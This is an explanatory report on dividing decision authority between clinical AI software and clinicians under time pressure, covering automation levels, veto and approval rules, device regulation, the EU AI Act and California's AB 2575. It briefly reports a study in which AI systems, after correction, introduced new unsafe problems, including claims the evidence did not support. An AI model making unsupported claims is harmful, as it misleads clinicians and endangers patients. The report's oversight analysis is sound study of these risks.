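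Even with the structured correction, only 39.6% of cases ended with the error repaired, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem. In another 21.4%, the system repaired the error but then introduced a new unsafe problem. Chen and colleagues suspect that systems keep applying a correction after new results have made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. By a rough calculation, such claims explain only about a third of the increase in new problems.

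The structured correction remains the better choice because it fixed far more errors than it introduced. The size of the added risk is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points), and clinicians disagreed a great deal about what counted as potentially harmful. Most of the systems were smaller models that a hospital could run itself, so the results may differ for the strongest current models.

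The stages in the hospital cases were usually about a day apart, so the study provides little evidence about corrections within minutes. An error also counts as repaired when the system's plan no longer contains it. The most common failure in the Chinese cases was omitting a time-critical action. If the system leaves out an urgent drug on Monday and recommends it on Tuesday after a correction, the error counts as repaired, even though the patient has gone a day without the drug.

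### What rollback leaves behind

Developers and hospitals can always switch the software off, which limits how many patients a fault affects. The main weakness of relying on rollback is that it can't protect the patients whose cases reveal the fault. In the worked example, monitoring took 27 days to detect the fault, while the dizzy woman had less than three hours.

Returning to the previous workflow also depends on staff still being able to do the work as well as before. Suppose the department's nurses identified 80% of critically ill patients before they had the software and 90% with it, and the faulty update reduces this to 75%. Switching the software off raises the figure to 80% if the nurses have kept their skills, but lowers it to 70% if two years of relying on the software have reduced their unaided performance to that level. Restoring the earlier version, if it still works, would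 be better in either case.

These numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how much skill clinicians lose. Finlayson and colleagues mention that over-reliance on software for reading mammograms made radiologists less likely to detect disease. That is a risk while the software is running, and it doesn't establish how radiologists perform once they stop using it. A hospital could check whether switching the software off is a safe fallback by measuring how well nurses triage without its recommendations on occasional shifts, although patients on those shifts would lose whatever benefit it provides.

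Sudden withdrawal creates another risk, because a warning system that is off looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. A nurse who doesn't know the system is off may take the lack of a warning as reassurance. The screen should show that it is off, and someone should tell each incoming shift. The department may also need extra staff, especially if it depends on the software to send patients with minor problems to a fast track. Hospitals need to make these preparations before a fault appears, because otherwise a harmful model may keep running while they prepare.

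After a rollback, the hospital still has to find the patients the faulty version misjudged. If it has recorded which version produced each recommendation, it can run the earlier version on the records of patients the faulty version assessed and list those who would have received a more urgent triage level. Nurses can reassess anyone on the list who is still in the waiting room, and doctors can review the records of those who went home and call back anyone who may still benefit from treatment.

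## Who decides when there is no time for review

Patients who are called back after a software rollback get help late. Before installing the software, a hospital can decide whether a recommendation takes effect only when a clinician agrees, or also when nobody responds. Most of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a nurse or doctor, which protects patients if somebody looks at the screen in time. In cardiac arrest, waiting for a clinician to respond can do more harm than acting on a wrong recommendation.

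### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | If the clinician is busy | If the clinician never responds | If the clinician is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | The information goes unread | Nothing happens | The software offers no competing answer |
| Advice after a first human judgement | The advice waits for that judgement | The advice never appears | The advice may prompt a correction |
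| Advice that needs approval | The patient waits | Nothing happens | A bad approval lets an error through, and a bad refusal blocks a good action |
| Action unless vetoed | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | The action goes ahead | A mistaken veto blocks a good action |
| Automatic action with later review | The review comes late | The action stands | The reviewer may reverse a good action or endorse a bad one |

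If a clinician doesn't respond to a recommendation, an approval rule blocks it and a veto rule lets it take effect. This difference would not have mattered to the dizzy woman, because the nurse and the software both chose level 3. But if the software had recommended level 2 while the nurse was busy with another patient, the woman would have moved up the queue within a minute or two under a veto rule, whereas under an approval rule she would have waited for the nurse to come back.

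An arrangement that calls for human review can also become one without it in practice. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes systems whose results are acted on without review because staff are overworked or lack the infrastructure. Some tuberculosis screening programmes in Tanzania go further and use software to read chest X-rays with no trained reader on site. The software's main attraction where radiologists are scarce is that it can be used this way. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go untreated and infect others. There are usually days or weeks to correct such a mistake, so later review could still help, but only if somebody is available to do it.

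### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ways of dividing decisions between a human and a computer on a scale of ten levels of automation. Inagaki (2003) gives a simplified version in *Adaptive Automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, a shortlist or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and these levels differ mainly in whether it informs the human afterwards.

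Inagaki holds that the human has final authority up to level 5 but not from level 6 onward. A veto also gives the human some authority, but only until the time to use it runs out. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an additional level, 6.5, at which the computer acts at once while announcing what it is going to do. Inagaki and his colleagues introduced this level for emergencies in which the computer can't wait to act but might confuse the operator if it acted without explanation.

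A single level of automation doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can have its own level. In the dizzy woman's case, the software did the analysis and suggested a decision, and the nurse carried it out. The mistake began with acquiring information, because nobody had seen her try to walk. Giving the software more or less authority over the decision would not have supplied that information.

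A US National Research Council committee discussed the same four functions for air traffic control. It concluded that computers could and should do much of the acquiring and analysing of information, but that human controllers should make the decisions, apart from certain decision aids then under development. It recommended automating decisions less when the risk was high. On that principle, a hospital would automate its most dangerous decisions least, but some of those decisions also allow the least time for a human to make them. Inagaki's analysis deals with this conflict.

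### The aborted take-off

If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must either abort the take-off or continue it and then make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and continue above it, because above V1 the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles.

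Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In his model, the engine alert may be false. The pilot may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, or may hesitate, unsure whether the alert is true. Wrong or late decisions lead to losses that depend on the circumstances. He then compared the expected loss after an alert when the human is in charge with the expected loss when the computer is.

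Inagaki concluded that the pilot should have authority over the decision when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simplified version, which is not Inagaki's own set of equations, shows why the answer changes. As in the treatment threshold described earlier, let q be the probability that an alert is true, B the benefit of acting on a true alert and C the harm of acting on a false one. Let s be the chance that the human fails to act on a true alert in the time left, and f the chance that the human acts on a false one. If the machine acts on every alert, the expected loss is (1 − q)C. If the human decides, it is qsB + (1 − q)fC. The machine therefore does better when

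s > (1 − q)(1 − f)C / (qB)

Time affects the result through s. A pilot with plenty of time will rarely miss a true alert, so s is small and the human should decide. As time runs out, s rises towards 1 and may cross the limit. If the human can't respond, s is 1 and f is 0, and the formula reduces to the ordinary treatment threshold, q > C/(C + B).

The table shows the limit if the human rejects four out of five false alerts. The 18% in the last two rows is the share of warnings that were true in the Copenhagen dispatch trial.

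| Share of alerts that are true | Harm of a false action, relative to the benefit of a true one | The machine does better if the human would miss more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | One fifth | 2% of true alerts |
| 90% | Equal | 9% |
| 18% | One fifth | 73% |
| 18% | Equal | No limit: the human should always decide |

Lack of time alone does not justify automatic action. If the machine's alerts are accurate, it should take over even from a fairly reliable human. But if most of them are false and acting on them is dangerous, it should never take over, no matter how little time is left.

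### Whether the reasoning carries over to patients

The general argument applies to any decision with a deadline, but it fits take-off unusually well because the crew know V1 before they start and instruments measure the aircraft's speed continuously. In medicine, the time available often starts running out before anyone is observing the patient. Staff may also underestimate how much time has passed, as they did in the head injury audit, so software that relies on their entries could transfer authority at the wrong moment.

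The pilot also has only two options, and the rule specifies which is right before V1 and which is right after it. Tranexamic acid nearly fits this pattern, since a bleeding patient should get it within the first three hours and not after. A triage nurse, however, has five levels to choose from, and the best choice for one patient depends on who else is waiting.

A machine can take over in an emergency only if it detects that something is wrong. The software produced no alert for the dizzy woman, so a rule allowing it to take over would not have applied to her. If it had been free to act on its ordinary recommendations, it would have put her in the level 3 queue without asking the nurse.

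The case for letting the machine decide is in one respect stronger when the user is a nurse rather than a pilot, because a pilot is at the controls during take-off, whereas a nurse may be in another room when a waiting patient deteriorates. The nurse's chance of missing a true alert therefore depends on how often they look at the screen as well as how fast they think.

Hospitals rarely know any of the quantities in the formula, but the Copenhagen trial allows a rough comparison. Automatic dispatch would be better there only if recognising one more arrest is worth 28 extra urgent dispatches.

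Inagaki also examined whether a better display would let the pilot keep authority throughout. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should abort before V1 but continue after it, and pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. He suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments he ran with two colleagues, however, decisions were less accurate with the improved display than when authority could shift between human and computer. A hospital could still easily adopt the idea by replacing a message such as "severe bleeding" with an instruction that takes account of the time since injury.

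Aircraft designers sometimes withhold true information from pilots. If a sensor detects an engine fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1, the speed above which the pilot should no longer abort the take-off. The pilot can't usefully deal with the fire before then and has more urgent things to do. A hospital could similarly hold back routine medication warnings during a resuscitation, though it would have to be sure that none of them mattered in the next few minutes.

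### Defibrillators and closed-loop devices

Some medical devices already act without waiting for a clinician's judgement. An automated external defibrillator, the kind found in public buildings, reads the heart rhythm through two pads on the chest and prepares a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock may correct. On many models the rescuer then presses a button to give the shock, which puts these models at level 5 on the scale. Fully automatic models give a spoken warning and then shock by themselves. Even at level 5 the device makes most of the decision, because the rescuer can withhold a shock but, on most public models, can't give one that the device has not advised.

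An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart all the time and can give a shock within seconds without anyone's approval. The drawback is that it sometimes shocks a patient who doesn't need it.

Closed-loop devices repeatedly take a measurement and adjust their output in response. Lenz, in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, explains that when the measurement comes from the patient's body, the patient becomes part of the control system. Clinicians may then be less involved in responding to changes in the patient's condition, which introduces new kinds of risk. A common example is an insulin pump that takes readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. It typically adjusts the dose every few minutes, including overnight, without anyone approving each change. Similar systems can adjust blood-pressure drugs during intensive care or surgery.

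FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives non-binding recommendations on design, testing outside patients, animal studies and labelling to manufacturers seeking permission to sell such devices. Four design features most affect who has authority, and the table gives typical examples.

| Device | Narrow task | Limits on action | Means of override | Fallback |
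|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public defibrillator | Detect a rhythm that a shock may correct | No shock for other rhythms | Don't press the button, or remove the pads | Rescuers continue chest compressions |
| Implanted defibrillator | Detect and stop dangerous rhythms | A set number of shocks in one episode | A clinician holds a magnet over the device | Resuscitation by people nearby |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Keep blood glucose near a target | A maximum dose, and a pause when glucose is too low | The patient pauses the pump or takes over dosing | A preset rate of insulin |
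| Closed-loop blood-pressure infusion | Keep blood pressure near a target | A minimum and maximum rate | A clinician switches to manual control | A safe fixed rate, with an alarm |

A fallback mode is what a device does when it can no longer control the treatment reliably, for example because a sensor has come loose. Switching off is not always safe. If a public defibrillator stops working, rescuers are no worse off than if they had no defibrillator. But a patient who depends on a blood-pressure drug may collapse within minutes if the infusion stops, and a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback the patient can tolerate until somebody arrives, and the device needs an alarm that reaches whoever will respond.

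The person who takes over may be poorly prepared. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a safe handover requires the human to understand the current situation. Aviation researcher Amy Pritchett argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that people are poor monitors, yet designers expect them to intervene at once in situations they rarely practise. She also criticises most autonomous systems because they can't recognise their own limits and call for help. A nurse who hasn't adjusted an infusion all night will need time to find out what dose the patient has been getting and why.

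An override also has to stop the machine from working against the human. In 1994 a pilot approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling that mode. The autopilot treated his efforts to descend as a disturbance and countered them with a stronger command to climb, and the aircraft crashed. A milder form of this conflict can occur with an automated insulin pump. If a patient eats sugar to correct low glucose, the pump may respond to the resulting rise with more insulin, unless the patient has paused it or it accounts for the sugar.

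Defibrillators and insulin pumps have an advantage over triage software because they soon measure the results of their actions. If a shock fails, the defibrillator can detect that the heart is still quivering. If a dose of insulin is too small, the next glucose readings stay high. Triage software gets no such feedback unless a nurse takes a new measurement. However, the feedback is useful only if the sensor is accurate. If a sensor wrongly reads low blood pressure, a system that gives a drug to raise blood pressure will keep increasing the dose until it reaches its maximum rate.

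### A doctor between the AI system and the patient

Researchers at Google, with a colleague at Harvard Medical School, tested the opposite arrangement, in which an AI system may talk to patients but may not advise them (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The system, g-AMIE, asks the patient about symptoms and medical history by text. A separate program checks each of g-AMIE's replies and removes anything that amounts to a diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient.

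When the system has enough information, it ends the conversation and writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads both alongside the full transcript. The doctor can edit the note, approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient. Because the doctor reviews the advice before it reaches the patient, this is an approval rule rather than automatic action with later review.

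The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups in 60 simulated scenarios with actors as patients: primary care doctors with less than five years' independent experience, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups followed the same ban on individual advice and sent their notes to an experienced doctor. g-AMIE did better than both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after the doctor's review were also better with g-AMIE.

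The result doesn't establish that g-AMIE is better than clinicians in ordinary practice. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* cautions that the team designed the workflow for AI and that clinicians have no training in it. Familiarity may well have affected the results. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the doctors on many measures, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest they were more used to this kind of restricted interview. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors less time than a full consultation, but the figures for full consultations came from earlier research.

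Under this arrangement, the patient waits for a doctor to review the case. That is acceptable for a rash or a sore knee if the review happens the same day, but it would be dangerous for the dizzy woman at home, who might describe her symptoms perfectly and then hear nothing for three hours. Read literally, the researchers' definition would count telling her to go to hospital as individual advice. One g-AMIE note reproduced in the paper fell short of the expected standard because it did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A doctor who sorts cases by the urgency given in such notes might open that one last.

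A hospital using this model would therefore need an exception for emergencies. The system could give every patient with certain symptoms a fixed instruction to seek immediate help and move those cases to the top of the doctor's list. Some patients would go to an emergency department unnecessarily, but no one would wait for approval of advice that every doctor would give.

### The case for approval and the case for acting first

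The best argument for requiring approval is that a clinician at the bedside can learn facts the software doesn't have. The nurse could have asked the dizzy woman to stand. Approval also limits repeated errors, because some nurses will refuse bad advice that software acting alone would apply to every patient. *Invisible Agents* argues that accountability usually follows the decision-maker and becomes unclear when no human reviews the result.

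These benefits depend on the approver being able to check what they approve. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend active human involvement in clinical decisions but accept that it may cause delay in emergencies. They also cite a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures that began in the software. A nurse who has three seconds to approve each level is likely to be blamed in this way.

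One argument for letting the computer act first is that people are least able to supervise it when they most need its help. The systems engineer William Rouse made this argument in 1988, writing that anyone with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Inagaki describes laboratory experiments that support him. In one, people who became tired while handling several tasks were less likely to switch on automation they were supposed to use. In another, letting the computer start the automation tended to work better than leaving the decision to people when their workload could rise suddenly. But other experiments favoured human control, including one in which people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to use automation.

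Accidents can be cited in favor of giving the final say to either the human or the machine. In 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany, and their warning systems instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, and the aircraft collided. If the warning system had been able to carry out its own instruction, the collision might not have happened. The Nagoya accident shows what can happen when a machine is able to resist its operator.

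Staff also have to accept the arrangement. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, considered such shifts of authority necessary for safety but noted that people might not accept them. Frequent shifts can also disrupt performance, as very short cycles did in an experiment that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. If software took over a triage desk whenever the queue passed ten patients, control might change hands several times an hour, and nurses would have to keep track of who was in charge.

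The evidence favours letting a machine act automatically when it measures the problem directly, is rarely wrong and has only one useful action to take, as a defibrillator does. Triage software doesn't meet these conditions when it lowers a patient's priority, because it may lack a fact that would change the decision, and nobody will notice a mistake quickly. The case for letting it raise a patient's priority automatically is much stronger.

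### Tools that may only raise urgency

Software with this restriction can move a patient from level 3 to the more urgent level 2 without approval, but only a nurse can move a patient to a less urgent level. Its mistakes are therefore mostly unnecessary upgrades. A doctor soon notices these, but they take time from other patients, and the queue described earlier gives an idea of how much.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients are urgent and the nurse misses 40 of them. The software upgrades 20 of those 40, along with some patients who aren't urgent.

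| Non-urgent patients upgraded by mistake | Average wait of all urgent patients | Wait of urgent patients still in the wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 19 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 80 of 800 | 16 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 240 of 800 | 19 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 400 of 800 | 24 minutes | 97 minutes |

With 80 false upgrades, the software helps urgent patients on average, and with 400 it harms them. The break-even point is 12 false upgrades for each urgent patient found. That is half the ratio calculated earlier because this queue, unlike the earlier one, includes urgent patients whom both the nurse and the software missed. These 20 patients remain in the slower line, and every unnecessary upgrade makes them wait longer.

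A hospital that didn't let its triage software recommend a lower level of urgency would also lose some of the software's benefit. In the three American departments, much of the time saved may have come from moving more patients to the fast track, which depends on those recommendations.

Nurses may also come to treat the absence of an upgrade as reassurance. Inagaki describes a driving experiment in which twenty students used a cruise control system that warned them when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to cope. After seven trials with correct warnings, the system failed to give one when it should have, and the students, used to being warned, responded significantly late. A hospital could reduce this risk by not displaying any sign of agreement when the software leaves a level unchanged, though nurses will still know that it is running.

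### Veto periods

A veto period lets the machine act if no one objects within a set time. Some combat aircraft have such a system. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does not respond firmly, the computer takes control and pulls the aircraft up.

The veto period has to end early enough to leave time for the treatment. If a patient must receive a drug within 60 minutes and preparing it takes 15, the longest possible veto period is 45 minutes. It may need to be shorter, since the patient's condition may be getting worse throughout.

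The earlier model of the consequence window gives a better estimate. The calculation keeps that model's error rate, harms and speed of noticing errors, and assumes that a wrong action can't be corrected once the machine has taken it. Let c be the harm that each minute of delay does to the average patient, on the same scale. Extending the period is worthwhile until an extra minute does as much harm as it prevents, which happens at

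v = 10 ln(0.0045/c) minutes

The figure 0.0045 is roughly the harm that checking prevents in the first minute (the 5% error rate times the 0.9 that each correction saves, divided by ten). For software that called in a thrombectomy team, the earlier estimates of delay put c between 0.0019 and 0.0033, so the best veto period would be three to nine minutes. For tranexamic acid, c was 0.0067, which is above 0.0045, so there should be no veto period.

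These results assume that staff always check the screen. If they check in only half of cases, the veto period for thrombectomy falls to less than two minutes, or to zero at the upper estimate of harm. If nobody checks, a veto period just adds delay, so it is least useful on a crowded night, when a hospital would be most tempted to rely on it.

Inagaki describes a computer simulation by Furukawa and colleagues that compared approval, veto and automatic action in part of the emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor leak. They varied the reliability of the human operators and the machines. The veto rule gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, while fully automatic action put the least mental load on the operator. The simulation can't be applied directly to a hospital, but it illustrates that the fastest arrangement may not be the easiest one for staff.

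### Provisional steps

Software can also start preparations that staff can easily stop. If it detects signs of a possible stroke, it could place a provisional order for a CT scan, reserve a bed or alert a nurse to check whether the patient can stand. The doctor still decides on treatment, but some of the preparation is done by then.

The burden of false alarms depends on which step the warning triggers. If a stroke warning is right 26% of the time, as calculated earlier for a less specific system, nurses would test about four patients for each stroke they found, which would take eight minutes at two minutes a test. Giving those four patients CT scans would be a much greater burden, because the scans expose patients to radiation and occupy a scanner that other patients need.

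Provisional steps need an expiry rule. Suppose the software raises a patient to level 2 for 15 minutes to give a nurse time to confirm the change. If the patient drops back to level 3 when nobody responds, the patient loses the protection because the nurse was busy. It is safer to keep the upgrade until someone cancels it, although unnecessary upgrades will then accumulate on busy nights and staff will have to clear them.

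### A second clinician

Hospitals can also ask a second person to check important decisions. If each clinician independently missed 17% of unsafe recommendations, as doctors did in the intensive care simulation, both would miss about 3%. In practice, their misses will overlap. If half of the unsafe recommendations the first clinician misses are plausible enough to fool anyone, both would miss at least about 8%.

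In a department with 200 patients a day, a two-minute second check of every triage level would take almost seven hours of staff time, nearly a full nursing shift. Each patient's delay is short if the second nurse is free, but unpredictable otherwise. One solution is to apply the more urgent of the two triage levels immediately and have the second clinician review it afterwards, so that the patient doesn't wait for the disagreement to be settled.

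A hospital could limit second checks to cases where the nurse and the software disagree. This would save most of the checking time, but it would have left out the dizzy woman. A rule based on symptoms, such as a second check for everyone with acute dizziness, would have included her. The second nurse would then check about 25 patients for each posterior stroke, which would take about 50 minutes at two minutes per patient.

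## How law treats urgency, reversibility and override

A hospital can have a second nurse check dizzy patients without asking permission, but it has less freedom with decision-support software, because regulators decide which products they must review before sale and how much control users must have. Lawmakers have also tried to protect clinicians who override AI. Many of these rules rest on an assumption about whether a clinician has time to catch a mistake.

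### The FDA's four criteria

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device. Congress narrowed the definition in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
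2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a clinician without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device. Hospitals can still use it, but it comes under FDA oversight, which for many products means a review before sale. The guidance is non-binding, but the criteria come from the statute.

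FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. The experiments described earlier support that only in part, since time pressure made pathology experts' AI-induced errors larger but not more frequent. The argument about review time is stronger, because a trauma doctor with 30 seconds left can't read a validation study, however clearly the manufacturer has written it.

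The agency's examples of devices include software that alerts a clinician to a possible stroke or sepsis, and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. None of the examples covers assigning an acuity level. The software that assigned level 3 to the dizzy woman would probably still count as a device, because the nurse has only a few minutes and the level determines how soon a doctor sees the patient.

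Software that reassessed waiting patients could also be a device because it would analyze repeated vital signs. FDA generally accepts a single set of vital signs as medical information, but it treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern fails the first criterion.

### Predicting an event within 24 hours

Software that gives one specific answer normally fails the third criterion. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. The agency illustrates this policy with pairs of similar products.

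| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA keeps its oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

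The two cardiovascular products can use the same inputs. A doctor who learns that a patient has a high long-term risk can look up the evidence and discuss it at the next appointment. If the software predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor has to decide today whether to send the patient to hospital.

The guidance gives 24 hours only as an example and doesn't define "time-critical", so it's unclear whether software that predicts an event within three days or a week would qualify. FDA also classes software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure as time-critical, without specifying the period the prediction covers. Drug interaction warnings can be exempt, even though a doctor may see one while ordering a clot-dissolving drug that must be given within the next 75 minutes. The classification depends on the manufacturer's intended use, so it can't change with the circumstances at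 the bedside.

Triage shows why the missing definition matters. The nurse had three to five minutes to choose a level, but staff had up to two and three-quarter hours to correct it. The agency's reasoning suggests that the shorter period is the relevant one, because the fourth criterion concerns review before the clinician acts. A manufacturer could still argue that a triage level is reviewable because nurses can amend it later.

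The criterion also takes no account of reversibility. Urgent advice to give oxygen and urgent advice to give a clot-dissolving drug would both fail it, although staff can turn the oxygen off. A lung transplant is irreversible, but software that estimates its risks can avoid enforcement because the decision isn't rushed. Device status is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a wrong recommendation can do.

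### What changed from the 2022 guidance

FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support placed the exclusion for time-critical software under the third criterion, and the 2026 version moved it to the fourth. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that many readers mistakenly took its removal from the third criterion to mean that such software could now be exempt. The National Law Review found a leftover reference under the third criterion and suggested that it might be an oversight. On 29 January 2026, three weeks after issuing the new guidance, FDA reissued it with a correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions. Several examples still describe time-critical software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

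Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software has not changed. The law firm also notes that the agency did not answer earlier questions about which decisions are time-critical.

The new position makes it clearer that the exclusion exists because urgency prevents clinicians from reviewing the software's recommendations. A manufacturer can test whether clinicians manage to review them in the time they have. FDA accepts alternative ways of enabling review and says some developers may need usability tests. But its sentence about critical, time-sensitive tasks leaves little room for an exception, and a test with obviously excessive doses, like those in the intensive care simulation, would not justify one.

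The exemption covers only software for clinicians. FDA considers software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device, but under some of the other policies that apply to it, FDA doesn't enforce the device rules. Covington notes that the guidance has nothing new on consumer tools. People who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital are even less able than a nurse to review the basis for its answer.

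### International risk categories

For more on risk, FDA refers readers to a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software into four categories, with IV the highest, based on the patient's situation and how much the software contributes to the decision.

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
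|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. In a serious situation, treatment is not normally time-critical, which the forum says lets users detect wrong recommendations. Having time to notice an error therefore lowers the category by one.

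The forum counts triage as driving clinical management. Software that triages possible stroke patients would therefore be in category III, while a similar tool for a disease that progresses more slowly would be in category II. If a product covers several situations, the highest category applies, so triage software that assesses both sprained ankles and strokes belongs in category III.

This scale is more informative than the American distinction between devices and exempt software, but it is not law, and each country decides how to use it. It also rests on the assumption that if there is time to detect an error, somebody will use it. In the case of the dizzy woman, nobody did until she got worse.

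### Reversibility and override in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include classifying emergency calls, prioritizing ambulance dispatches and triaging emergency patients. It would cover both the Copenhagen dispatch software and the American triage system if companies sold them in the EU. Developers can claim an exemption for some minor tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating a person's health.

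Software can also be high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment into at least class IIa, which requires such an assessment. If a decision based on the software could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health, the software is in class III, the highest. This rule refers directly to irreversibility, whereas the FDA's fourth criterion refers only to the time available for review.

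When the European Commission considers adding uses to Annex III of the AI Act, Article 7(2)(i) requires it to consider how easily people can correct or reverse an AI system's outcome with the technical means available. Under the same provision, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. A nurse may be able to change a wrong triage level in seconds, but if the patient has suffered from the wait, the developer therefore can't argue that the error was harmless, because amending the record doesn't reverse the clinical harm.

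However, the provision doesn't distinguish between minor and severe harms. An extra twenty minutes of pain and a destroyed brainstem are both harms to health, so neither counts as easily reversible. Article 7 also applies only when the Commission changes the list. It doesn't require a hospital to consider reversibility before acting on a particular recommendation.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop them safely. Those people must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This means the triage nurse must be able to enter level 2 when the screen shows level 3, or change a 3 already in the record.

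The Act sets no minimum time for oversight. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a regulator could argue that a screen allowing the nurse three seconds does not provide real oversight. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data, such as faces, and not for triage. Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though "support" could reasonably include enough staff to look at the recommendations.

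These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Article 14 would then matter to hospitals only to the extent that later medical-device rules adopted it.

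### California's AB 2575

American lawmakers have treated override as a matter of employee protection. The Right to Override Act, introduced in Congress in October 2025, would protect health professionals who override AI recommendations, but it has not become law. California's legislature passed AB 2575 in August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

An early version put override at the centre. According to California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), the April text required health facilities to notify staff that they could override the software when, in their judgment, this was appropriate for the patient. The official summary of the final version, in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), mentions no such notice. It describes three main provisions:

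- A declaration of state policy that workers providing direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment within their scope of practice.
- A ban on retaliation by employers, which the state's Labor Commissioner would enforce.
- A limit on one legal defence. A company or hospital that developed, modified, selected or deployed the software could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden it.

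The ban on retaliation would have protected workers whether they relied on the software or declined to, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Both a nurse who accepted level 3 in good faith and one who entered level 2 instead could have invoked it.

National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* gives the supporters' case. The union argued that nurses catch errors that would otherwise reach patients, and that they need to be able to override unsafe outputs without fear of punishment. It also wanted to stop developers and hospitals from scapegoating the clinician who used the tool.

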